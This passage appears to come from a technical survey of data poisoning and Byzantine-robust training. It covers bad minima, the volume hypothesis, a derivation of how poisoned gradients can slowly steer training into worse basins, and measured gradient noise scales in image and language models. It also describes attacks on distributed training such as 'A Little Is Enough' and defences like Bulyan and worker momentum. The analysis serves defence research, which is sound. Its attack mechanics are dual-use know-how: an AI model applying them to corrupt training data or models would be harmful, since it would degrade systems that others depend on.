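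The resulting models classified about 100% of the clean training images correctly. Their test accuracy varied widely with the size and weight of the attack set, and the worst models did about as well as random guessing. Test accuracy varied much less without an attack set. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of random initial weights and six runs of each. Average test accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 84.6%, and training accuracy was always perfect.

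These results show that the bad minima exist, but give little information about how easily an attacker could reach them. With a full attack set, the mislabelled images made up 80% of the CIFAR-10 data and over 99% of the MNIST data. No robust gradient estimator is claimed to work when most of the data are corrupted.

Huang and colleagues used a similar method, with a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on extra images from the same distribution. Their two ResNet-18 models for SVHN, with test errors of 2.9% and 71.8%, differed only in whether training included this term. They also tested how close the bad minima are to the path of normal training. On a toy problem with two interleaved spirals, SGD ended with a test accuracy of 98.5%. They then restarted from points along its path and added the term that rewards wrong answers. They found minima near each of these points with perfect or near-perfect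 training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

A model can fit its training data and still have high test error even when its training loss is convex. In the same paper, a linear classifier with about 300,000 features fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images but had a test accuracy of 49%, while a ResNet of similar size reached 92%. The linear classifier's training loss is convex, so its test error is high because it generalizes poorly from the training sample to the population.

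A third experiment changed the network's starting point and kept the final training data clean. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019), the first stage made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave each copy a random label, so it needed no knowledge of the true labels. The network trained on these copies until it had memorised them. In the second stage, it trained on the original images with their true labels.

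For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the final test accuracy depended on the start and on the training recipe:

| Recipe for the second stage | Random start | Start from memorised random labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
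| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case. The test accuracies are typical of 2019, and the gaps between columns matter more than the absolute values. With plain SGD, the gap reached 40 points on CIFAR-100. The pattern held across four architectures and four datasets, though DenseNet lost less test accuracy than the others.

Of the three remedies, data augmentation and weight decay change the loss. Data augmentation adds random crops and flips of the images, which a model that fits the originals may not fit. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero in proportion to the weights, so a bad minimum of the clean loss is generally no longer stationary for the loss that training minimises. Momentum changes neither the loss nor its stationary points, yet it closed almost the whole gap by itself. This is good evidence that the outcome depends on the path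 of training as well as on the loss landscape.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, relative to the length of the final weight vector. For this network, plain SGD moved the weights 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the memorised one, so it seems to have made only the changes needed to fit the true labels. With all three remedies, the distance from the memorised start was 12.4. Much of that distance came from the weights shrinking, since a ratio of 12.4 implies that the initial weight vector was at least 11 times as long as the final one.

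Weight decay does not always solve this problem. According to *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025), gradient descent with weight decay from small initial weights can converge to a spurious local minimum of the regularised loss that fits the training data almost perfectly.

### Did the bad models have small clean gradients?

The papers by Wu, Huang, Liu and their colleagues report training accuracy, but not the norm of the clean gradient. A network can classify every training example correctly by a narrow margin and still have a substantial loss and gradient. Wu and colleagues found some negative curvature at their solutions, which they attributed to stopping the optimizer before it converged to a strict minimum.

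However, any such classifier can be turned into an approximately stationary point without changing its predictions. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that once a ReLU network fits all the training data, scaling up the weights of any layer sends the cross-entropy loss to zero while the classifier stays the same. The gradient also goes to zero. Take two classes, and let an example's margin be the network's score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one. Multiplying the last layer by c ≥ 1 multiplies every margin by c, and the norm of the clean gradient is then at most

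c·G·e^(−cm),

where m is the smallest margin before scaling and G is the largest norm of any margin's gradient with respect to the weights. With m = 1, G = 100 and c = 20, the bound is about 0.000004.

So if one of these bad models fits every clean example with a positive margin, there are parameters with an arbitrarily small clean gradient and the same clean test error. We still don't know whether the models in the experiments had small gradients when training stopped, though training a model further on data it already fits usually shrinks both the loss and the gradient.

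Peleg and Hein also describe a case in which small gradients did stop training at a worse model. They trained small networks on 16 uncorrupted images to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart, and kept those with perfect training accuracy. The average test accuracy was 96.3% with a standard initialization and 83.6% with initial weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The larger weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are already small once the network fits the data, and SGD almost stops.

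### The volume hypothesis

Random initial weights led to good models in nearly all of these experiments. Wu and colleagues explain this by the size of the basins. Training ends at a given minimum if the initial weights fall in its basin, and the basins of good minima may be so much larger than the others that random weights almost never lead to a bad minimum. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) also uses random initial weights to define the probability that an optimizer finds a given function. The volume hypothesis is the broader claim that good solutions occupy most of the parameter space that fits the data.

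High dimension makes this plausible because small differences in width multiply across dimensions. If one region is 1% narrower than another in each of a million directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10^4,365.

Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of the region around each minimum where the training loss stays below 0.1, using the distance to the region's edge in 3,000 random directions. For SVHN, the estimated volumes around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

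Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show that this kind of estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small, because most random directions miss the long, thin parts of the region. They reduced the error by sampling flatter directions more often, and measured the region in which a network's outputs stay close to those of the trained network. For a CIFAR-10 network with 3.4 million parameters, the poisoned version still had the smaller volume, as Huang found, though it had the larger volume until about step 30,000 of training.

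Even with a better estimator, both papers would measure only the region around the final weights where the network performs or behaves similarly. The chance of reaching a minimum from a random start depends on its basin, which may extend much further, though the two sizes are probably related.

A more direct test is to sample random weights until a network fits the training data. If the volume hypothesis were the whole explanation, these networks would do about as well as trained ones. Chiang and colleagues had found that they did, but Peleg and Hein traced that result to the poor initialization described above. In the task with 16 images, random sampling gave an average accuracy of 82.8%, close to SGD's 83.6% with large initial weights but far below its 96.3% with standard ones. When they started SGD from the randomly sampled networks, test accuracy improved in almost every case. SGD can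 therefore improve a network that already fits the training data perfectly, at least when the margins are narrow enough to leave a useful gradient.

The amount of data seems to explain some of the disagreement. An early study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), found that most of the parameter volume with zero training error on a spiral dataset gave high test accuracy. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested training set sizes between the extremes, using a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings fit the training data at each level of test accuracy. With 30 MNIST training images, the typical perfectly fitting version of the base network had a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the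 gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5.

The gap shrank between 30 and 600 images for all three architectures on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), although for one network it rose again between 300 and 600. The networks' weights could only be 1 or −1, so the study can show how common good solutions are but not whether they are stationary points. A 13.5-point difference remained at 600 images, and it is unclear how much of it would persist with datasets of a realistic size.

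### What happens to the minima as clean data grow

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) asked why training on a small dataset never finds the much better models that would fit it equally well. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them. Its test accuracy is 97.7%, whereas the same network trained on 60 images reaches 67.5%. Both models have low clean loss on the 60 images, but their test errors differ by about 30 points.

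Fan and colleagues compared the volumes of such models, again using the region where the training loss is below 0.1. When they measured volume on the small dataset, the model trained on little data had the larger volume, although its test error was much higher. The volume hypothesis can explain why training finds this model, but a large volume does not guarantee low test error. Flatness does not guarantee it either, since *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves that interpolating solutions that overfit can be arbitrarily flat.

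Adding clean data almost always shrinks the volumes of the existing minima, and those that do not fit the new examples are no longer minima. Minima found by training on the larger dataset are also smaller. On MNIST, the largest distance from the minimum to the edge of its region fell by about a third for each tenfold increase in data, and this power law held across three orders of magnitude. Mislabelled data reduced the volume more than the same amount of correctly labelled data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to noticeably reduce the volume, with some exceptions on CIFAR-10.

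The pattern does not always hold. On the spiral problem and on modular arithmetic, training on larger datasets sometimes found minima that were smaller than others that fitted the same data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many similar small minima whose total volume is large. This could be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because nobody has measured that total.

The volume argument is weaker protection against an attacker than against chance, because it applies only when training starts from a random point and follows only the clean loss. Liu and colleagues chose the starting point, and Wu, Huang and their colleagues added a poisoning term throughout training. Bad minima that a random start rarely reaches can still lie close to the training path, as in the spiral experiment, where a sustained push was enough to reach them.

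## How can poisoned data move training to a worse basin while the clean gradient stays small?

Bad minima can lie close to the path of normal training, so an attacker may need only a modest push to reach them. A robust gradient estimator keeps the push below Δ at each step, but the push can point the same way for thousands of steps. Wherever the clean gradient is smaller than Δ, the push can determine the direction of training.

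### Steering where the slope is gentle

In this section, F is the clean empirical loss. Each update changes the parameters by

−η(∇F(w) + e), with ‖e‖ ≤ Δ,

where η is the step size and e is the error that remains after robust estimation. In the worst case, the attacker chooses e freely within this limit, so the estimate can be any vector within Δ of the clean gradient.

A small enough step still lowers F wherever the clean gradient is longer than Δ. Where it is shorter, the attacker can make the update point in any direction. If the attacker chooses straight uphill, training moves η(Δ − ‖∇F(w)‖) per step. For a general direction, let a be the slope of F in that direction and b the length of the rest of the gradient. The attacker must cancel both, so training can move at most η(√(Δ² − b²) − a) per step in that direction. This is positive whenever a² + b², which equals ‖∇F(w)‖², is below Δ².

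The attacker can therefore lead training along any path on which the clean gradient norm stays below Δ, provided the steps are small enough to follow it. The easiest way out of a basin usually runs along a valley floor and over the lowest pass. The gradient there points along the path, so the slope must stay below Δ. This means a pass of height H must be more than H/Δ away along the path. With Δ = 0.1, for example, the attacker can cross a pass of height 0.5 only if the path to it is longer than 5.

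Every point on such a path satisfies ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ Δ, so this bound holds in the good basin, in the worse basin and at the highest point on the path between them.

This analysis covers methods that use a robust estimate at every update. Sever is less restrictive because it examines gradients only after the learner has finished fitting. While the learner runs, nothing limits the influence of the remaining poisoned examples, and only the final parameters need a small clean gradient.

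### How fast the clean loss can rise

The attacker cannot raise the clean loss quickly this way. To first order in η, one step changes F by −η∇F(w) · (∇F(w) + e). The worst error points directly against the gradient, and the rise is then

η‖∇F(w)‖(Δ − ‖∇F(w)‖).

Where the clean loss is flat, the attacker can move the parameters quickly, but the loss does not rise. Where its slope is close to Δ, the parameters hardly move. The rise per step is the slope times the distance moved, which is largest at a slope of Δ/2, so the clean loss rises by at most ηΔ²/4 per step.

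Larger steps loosen this bound. If F is L-smooth and η ≤ 1/L, including the second-order term gives a limit of ηΔ²/(4 − 2ηL). At the largest step size, η = 1/L, this is Δ²/(2L), twice the first-order value. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves the same bound for that step size, also for errors that an adversary chooses within a distance Δ.

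Raising the clean loss by H therefore takes at least about 4H/(ηΔ²) steps. With η = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, the loss can rise by at most about 0.00025 per step, so raising it from zero to 2.3, the loss of uniform guessing among ten classes, takes at least 9,200 steps. An ordinary CIFAR-10 run of 200 passes through the data in batches of 128 has about 78,000 steps, so the number of steps alone would not rule out this rise. Halving Δ makes the minimum four times as long and also rules out every path whose slope exceeds the new Δ.

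Stopping training as soon as the robust gradient estimate becomes shorter than 2Δ prevents it from climbing out of a basin. Until then, the clean gradient is longer than Δ and the clean loss falls at every step. But the run may stop on a plateau with a high loss, and the rule requires a reliable value for Δ. Neural network training usually continues well beyond this point.

### A worked example

Consider a model with one parameter and the clean loss

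F(w) = 0.08(1 − cos w).

The clean loss 0.08(1 − cos w) has minima with zero loss at w = 0 and w = 2π, separated by a barrier of height 0.16 at w = π. Its slope, 0.08 sin w, never exceeds 0.08 in magnitude. Let Δ = 0.1 and η = 1, and suppose training has already reached w = 0. The attacker pushes w to the right by 0.1 at every step, so each update adds 0.1 − 0.08 sin w to w.

Treating the steps as continuous time, the number of steps needed to get from 0 to w is the integral of 1/(0.1 − 0.08 sin w). It gives these values:

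| Position w | Steps so far | Clean loss | Clean gradient | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| π/2 | 42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| π | 83 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3π/2 | 94 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| 2π | 105 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The general limit is a rise of 0.0025 per step, so reaching the top takes at least 64 steps. The actual climb takes 83 steps because the slope is not always at its most favourable value of 0.05. Past the top, the clean gradient also pulls training to the right. If the push fades near w = 2π, training stops there with zero clean gradient, but if the push ends before w = π, training slides back to 0.

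Poisoned data could produce a push that fades in this way. Suppose 1% of the examples are poisoned, and each has the loss 10|w − 2π|, rounded off near its minimum. Their gradients have size 10 and point the same way, so they add a push of 0.1 until the model fits them at w = 2π, where the push disappears. They also add about 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance of the gradients. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1, this is no more than the clean variance, and a variance filter may not remove the poisoned examples. The total loss then falls all the way from w = 0 to w = 2π, so it no longer has the original minimum. At w = 2π the model fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly.

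The two minima have the same clean loss, so only their test error distinguishes them. Poisoned data can also move training to a minimum with higher clean loss. Adding 0.01w to F raises the greatest slope to 0.09, which is still below Δ. Each minimum is then 0.063 higher than the one to its left, and the same push moves training from one to the next in about 152 steps. After 16 crossings, or about 2,400 steps, the clean loss has risen by about 1. If the push stops, training settles at a nearby minimum, where the clean gradient is again zero.

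Training crosses only if Δ exceeds the steepest slope, which is 0.08 in the original example. The full crossing then takes 2π/√(Δ² − 0.08²) steps, which is 105 for Δ = 0.1 and 495 for Δ = 0.081. For Δ below 0.08, training stops partway up the slope, where the clean gradient equals Δ, and returns to w = 0 when the push ends. Measuring gradient spread is therefore important for judging whether drift is realistic.

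### Why a convex loss has no second resting place

A convex clean loss has no worse basin for an attacker to move training into. Along any straight line away from a minimum, its slope never decreases, so once the loss starts to rise, it never falls again. Poisoned data can hold training away from the minimum, but once the poisoning stops, gradient descent returns to the lowest clean loss.

The push can still move the parameters far. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least ξ, training stays within about Δ/ξ of the minimum. But if the slope levels off below Δ, a constant push of size Δ moves the parameters away without limit. This happens, for example, with the loss 0.08√(1 + w²) and Δ = 0.1. A convex loss can also have many minimisers with the same clean loss but different test errors, and an attacker can move training from one to another without raising the clean loss.

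Gradient domination has a similar effect without convexity. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* that, under a generalized Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, gradient descent converges to a small neighbourhood of the optimum if the errors are small enough. They show that the condition holds for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The small-error requirement matters for losses that level off, like the one above.

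Yin and colleagues compare a convex loss, (w − 1)², with a double well, (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. On the convex loss, gradient descent ends close to the minimum from any starting point. On the double well, an attacker who can change the gradient by at most Δ = 0.1 cannot move training from one minimum to the other, because the slope between them reaches 0.385. But within 0.1 of the local maximum, the clean gradient is smaller than 0.1, so the attacker can cancel it and keep training there. If the starting point is chosen uniformly between −1 and 1, this happens with probability 10%, and the loss stays near 0.25, its value at the local maximum.

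The same method creates fake minima near saddle points in higher dimensions. Near a saddle with downward curvature λ, the gradient along the escape direction is at most λr within a distance r. In the paper's two-dimensional example, training that starts at a random point in this region never leaves if Δ ≥ λr. If Δ is half of λr, training is trapped with about 61% probability.

Their algorithm, ByzantinePGD, counters this with random jumps large enough to leave the trapped region. It returns a point with a clean gradient of at most 4Δ and no strong downward curvature. They also prove that no algorithm using such estimates can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2. Like other second-order methods, ByzantinePGD can still return a poor local minimum.

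### Choosing the basin early

An attacker can also act early in training, when the clean gradient is still much longer than Δ. The attacker cannot stop the clean loss from falling then, but an error at right angles to the gradient can turn the update by up to 5.7 degrees when Δ is a tenth of the gradient's length. Near the boundary between two basins, a turn that small can determine which basin training enters. Training then converges normally, and the clean gradient ends up small.

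Ordinary networks are very sensitive to small weight changes at the start of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same data in the same order, with one small change to the weights of one copy. They measured the barrier between the two final networks, which is how much the training loss rises along the straight line connecting them. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the initial weights by 0.01% produced a large barrier, and even changing a single weight was enough.

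The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. In the second half of training, only changes as large as about 10% of the scale of the initial weights led to a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found that a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ early in training can lead to a substantial barrier.

These experiments suggest that a small early perturbation can change the outcome of training, but not that it makes the outcome worse. Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training so that the networks reached similar training and test performance. A random perturbation therefore seems to lead to one of several basins that are about equally good, and an attacker would have to find a perturbation that leads to a bad one.

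The stability late in training does not rule out the slow drift derived above. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, after which the clean gradient could pull them back, but an attacker using slow drift pushes the weights at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, 10,000 steps could move the weights by up to 100 if nothing resisted the push. Barriers on a straight line may also overstate the resistance, since the attacker can use a curved path. Earlier work that Kwok and colleagues cite suggests that curved paths connect most or all minima. It is unclear whether such paths also lead to minima with high test error, and whether their slopes are gentle enough for slow drift.

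### What attacks on distributed training did

The clearest experimental warning came from El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. They argued that "convergence is not enough": an attacker can leave the convergence proofs intact and still make training converge to a useless model. They tested three aggregation rules with such proofs:

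- **Krum** picks the submitted gradient that is closest to its nearest neighbours.
- **GeoMed** picks the submitted gradient with the smallest total distance to all the others.
- **Brute** averages the most tightly clustered group of n − f gradients, where f of the n workers are corrupt.

All three rely on distances between whole vectors, which ordinary noise makes large in high dimensions. An attacker can therefore submit the honest average with one coordinate changed by about as much as those distances. If honest gradients differ by about δ in each coordinate, El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that Brute accepts a change of up to about δ√(d/2). This is 200δ for their MNIST network, which has 80,000 parameters, and about 700δ for their CIFAR-10 network, which has a million. For Krum and GeoMed, the limit also grows with the number of corrupt workers.

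In the MNIST experiment, 27 of 57 workers were corrupt for Krum and GeoMed, and 5 of 11 for Brute. The attack stopped after the first 50 epochs, where an "epoch" in this paper is a single round in which each worker sends one gradient. Brute recovered, but with Krum and GeoMed the model was still ineffective at least 950 epochs later, although all workers were honest by then. This resembles entering a different basin early more than the slow drift in the cosine example.

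On CIFAR-10, the attack continued throughout training, with 18 of 39 workers corrupt for Krum and GeoMed and 5 of 11 for Brute. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's test accuracy was down by 33%, GeoMed had not produced a useful model, and Brute had kept its accuracy. All three rules failed when the initial step size was five times larger.

These conditions are extreme, since nearly half of the workers are corrupt and the gradient errors grow with the dimension. Estimators with an error of order σ√ε would not allow a change of hundreds of standard deviations in one coordinate. The experiments are good evidence that a proof of convergence does not protect a model, but weaker evidence about what an attacker can do with a small Δ.

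#### Bulyan and its limits

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a defence called Bulyan, which adds a check on each coordinate to an existing rule such as Krum:

1. Apply the existing rule repeatedly, each time setting aside the gradient it selects, until there are n − 2f of them.
2. For each coordinate, find the median of the selected values.
3. Average the n − 4f values closest to that median.

This defense needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f corrupt ones, so fewer than a quarter can be corrupt. Each coordinate of the result then lies, on average, within order s/√d of an honest worker's value, where s is the standard deviation of a whole honest gradient and d is the number of coordinates, so the attacker can no longer hide a large change in a single coordinate.

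With 9 of 39 workers corrupt, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the attack damaged models trained with Krum and GeoMed. On MNIST, Krum and GeoMed also withstood the attack when the initial step size was 0.2 instead of 1, but they learned more slowly. Without an attack, Bulyan also slows learning when batches are small, but the slowdown was minor at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

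Bulyan's bound still allows a small change in every coordinate at once. Changes of s/√d in all d coordinates form a vector of length s, which can be longer than the clean gradient. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) used an attack of this form. The corrupt workers estimated each parameter's mean and standard deviation from their own data, and all submitted the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. With 20% of workers corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 52% under Bulyan, from 59.6% without an attack to about 29%, and by 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%, because the honest workers diluted the shift.

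The corrupt workers all shift in the same direction. Spectral filters such as Sever are designed to detect this pattern, but rules that treat each coordinate separately miss it.

#### Pushes that add up over time

The shift in this attack is small compared with the noise in any single round, but it always points the same way. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that every aggregation rule that ignores earlier rounds, including Bulyan, has this weakness. Even for losses that curve upward at a rate ξ, some problems leave an excess loss of order εs²/ξ however long training runs, where ε is the share of corrupt workers. This has the same form as the floor under gradient domination, with s√ε as the gradient error. For nonconvex losses, the same persistent shift can move training out of a basin. A review in *Theoretical Foundations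 of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) also concludes that a robust aggregation rule alone is not sufficient.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients. Averaging partly cancels the noise in honest workers' gradients but not the attacker's constant shift, which makes the shift easier to detect. Momentum therefore reduces Δ by reducing the spread.

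*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same principle to expel corrupt workers. Its algorithm adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and permanently removes workers whose totals are too far from the rest. After T rounds, a constant shift b adds up to bT, while honest noise of size V adds up to only about V√T, so the shift exceeds the noise after about (V/b)² rounds. With this filter, training provably converges to approximate local minima with an arbitrarily small gradient, even if almost half of the workers are corrupt. The guarantee covers a constant fraction of the rounds and does not specify which local minimum training reaches.

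These defences probably help less against poisoned examples in a single shared dataset. They work because honest workers draw fresh random batches, so the differences between workers average out. But differences between individual examples mostly persist. An unusual but correct image can pull the model in the same direction every time training uses it, much as a poisoned one does.

#### Gradients sent directly, and gradients nobody logged

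The corrupt workers in these experiments sent arbitrary gradients (El Mhamdi and colleagues) or arbitrary parameters (Baruch and colleagues) instead of poisoning data, and they could adapt to each round. A data poisoner must choose examples before training and can push the model only with gradients of the loss on those examples. The cosine example shows that fixed examples can in principle produce a suitable push, but showing that poisoned data alone can damage neural networks requires separate evidence.

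It is also unclear whether the useless models had small clean gradients. Both El Mhamdi et al. and Baruch et al. report test accuracy but not the norm of the clean gradient. A model that remains useless for 950 honest rounds may be at a poor local minimum, on a plateau where most units are off, or in a steep region where steps of size 1 overshoot. In the steep region, the clean gradient would be large. The convergence proofs concern the limit of training, and 1,000 rounds may not have been long enough to approach it.

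Two other studies come closer to tracking the clean gradient while an attack moves a trained network from a good basin to a bad one, but neither does so, and no other published experiment appears to have done it. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) examines the norm and direction of gradients during training on poisoned data, because the final training loss can look normal after a targeted attack. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) measures the variance of honest gradients relative to their norm, but only over the first 100 steps.

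The claim that training can drift between basins without the clean gradient ever exceeding Δ therefore rests on the derivation. It would be fairly simple to test, because experimenters who plant the poison know which examples are clean. They could start from a well-trained network, apply the attack, and record the clean loss, clean gradient norm and test error throughout.

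## Is the gradient error large enough in real training for this to happen?

Slow drift requires the gradient error Δ to exceed the clean gradient along the attacker's path. Nobody seems to have measured both in the same neural network, but several groups have measured a closely related ratio in order to choose batch sizes. Their measurements suggest that, at 1% corruption, Δ can exceed the clean gradient in image classifiers, especially late in training, but probably does not in language model pretraining.

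### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define the gradient noise scale as

B = V / ‖∇F(w)‖²,

where V is the total variance of the per-example gradients, summed over all parameters. The average gradient of a batch of b examples has an expected squared error of V/b, so B is the batch size at which the noise is as large as the gradient itself. Measuring it is cheap. The squared length of a batch gradient exceeds ‖∇F(w)‖² by V/b on average, so comparing two batch sizes gives both V and the true gradient norm.

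Robust estimation depends on the gradient spread σ, which covers only the direction of greatest variance. If that direction holds a share p of the total variance, then σ² = pV, and

Δ ≈ σ√ε = √(εpB) · ‖∇F(w)‖.

Ignoring constants, the gradient error exceeds the clean gradient when εpB is greater than 1. Suppose B is 1,000 and a tenth of the variance lies in one direction, so p is 0.1. Then σ is 10 times the gradient norm, and 1% corruption makes Δ equal to the gradient norm. A theorem that bounds the clean gradient by about Δ then guarantees no improvement, because the current model already meets the bound.

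### Measured noise scales

McCandlish and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million labelled photographs. The noise scale was between 2,000 and 100,000 images in the main phase of training and reached hundreds of thousands or millions near the end. They had expected it to grow, because the gradient shrinks during training while the variance stays roughly the same.

The largest public collection of measurements is *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 433 training runs of image classifiers, image generators (diffusion transformers) and GPT-style language models, with 11 million to a billion parameters. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the noise scale of two OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

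The last column of the table shows how large p must be for Δ to equal the clean gradient at 1% corruption.

| Model and data | Noise scale | Share of variance needed in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, main phase (McCandlish and colleagues) | 2,000 to 100,000 images | 5% to 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, end of training (McCandlish and colleagues) | up to millions of images | 0.01% at one million |
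| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (Aach and colleagues) | up to tens of thousands of images | 0.5% at 20,000 |
| Diffusion transformers on ImageNet (Aach and colleagues) | hundreds of images | 33% at 300 |
| GPT-style models on web text (Aach and colleagues) | up to a million tokens, or about 250 documents of 4,096 tokens | 41% |
| OLMo 1B and 7B (Merrill and colleagues) | at most a few dozen documents of 4,096 tokens | over 100%, so impossible |

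The language model figures depend on what counts as one example. An attacker who poisons web text usually plants whole documents, so the document is the natural unit, and the noise scale looks much smaller when counted in documents than in tokens. The comparison with Δ uses the ratio itself, so it is little affected by Merrill and colleagues' conclusion that the noise scale is an unreliable guide to the best batch size.

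None of these studies measured p. If the variance were spread evenly over 11 million parameters, p would be about one in ten million, and Δ would be far below the clean gradient in every row. The variance of real gradients is probably much less even. Karimireddy and colleagues note that gradients of images from the same class are much closer together than gradients of images from different classes. With ten classes, the differences between the class averages span at most nine directions. If these differences account for half of the total variance, at least one direction has at least 5.6% of the total, well above the 0.5% that the CIFAR-10 row requires. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.05%, which is enough near the end of training but not in the main phase.

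Making the model larger does not seem to help. Aach and colleagues found similar noise scales across model sizes at the same training loss, and larger models ended with higher noise scales because they reached lower losses. The learning rate matters more. In one GPT-style model, changing it by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten, which would change the ratio of Δ to the clean gradient by about a factor of three.

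The noise may also grow as an attack proceeds. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) finds that the gradient variance of OLMo2 language models increases as the weights move away from their initial values. The experiments moved the weights in random directions, without training. If the same holds for weights that drift during an attack, Δ is larger once the attacker has pushed the model far from its initial weights.

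### Heavy tails

The estimate Δ ≈ σ√ε is a worst case over all distributions with spread σ. If the clean gradients had Gaussian tails, the best estimators would reach an error of order σε√log(1/ε), about five times smaller at 1% corruption. Language-model gradients appear to have heavier tails, which make poisoned gradients harder to distinguish from rare clean ones. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed gradient noise in a small GPT model trained on web text.

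In the same experiments, the size of the noise was proportional to the size of the gradient. If this held throughout training, Δ would be a fixed multiple of the clean gradient. With a multiple below 1, a robust method would keep making progress however small the gradient became, and this kind of drift could not start. But strict proportionality conflicts with the growth of the noise scale in the other studies, so relying on it would be unwise.

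Some robust rules have a large gradient error even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues note that Krum and the medians favour values near the middle of the data, so they estimate the mean badly when the distribution is skewed. For one heavy-tailed distribution, the mean is 1.5 and the median is 1.26, and the gap remains however many samples there are. The researchers also tested an uneven version of MNIST in which half of the images belonged to one class and a quarter to another. Models trained with these rules learned only those two classes. For the eight rare classes, the gradient error was about as large as the signal.

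### Batches and momentum

In distributed training, each worker sends the average gradient of a batch of b examples, which has variance V/b. The ratio of this variance to the squared norm of the clean gradient is therefore B/b, where B is the noise scale. With a noise scale of 10,000 and batches of 100, the ratio is 100, so the random error in an honest worker's gradient is about ten times as long as the clean gradient.

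This explains how Baruch and colleagues could do serious damage with changes that stayed within the normal spread of honest updates. If a fifth of the workers add a shift of ordinary length in the same direction, the plain average moves by about twice the length of the clean gradient, while the honest deviations mostly cancel.

Larger batches lower the ratio but cost more computation. Worker momentum lowers it almost for free. The running average that each worker sends is

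m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t,

where g_t is its latest batch gradient. If the clean gradient barely changes over the averaging period, momentum preserves it and multiplies the variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 for the common choice β = 0.9. In the example, the ratio falls from 100 to about 5. With 20% of workers corrupt and p = 0.1, Δ falls from 1.4 times the clean gradient to about 0.3 times, which is enough to stop the drift.

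El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this idea with two attacks and six defences in 736 configurations, each run five times. Worker momentum improved accuracy in every case where an attack had lowered the best test accuracy by at least 20%. It recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases and less in the rest.

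According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the convergence proof by Karimireddy and colleagues requires knowing the gradient variance in advance and holds only when at most 1/9.7 (about 10%) of workers are corrupt. The recent proof for Muon by Malinovsky and colleagues also relies on writing each honest worker's momentum as a weighted average of its past gradients.

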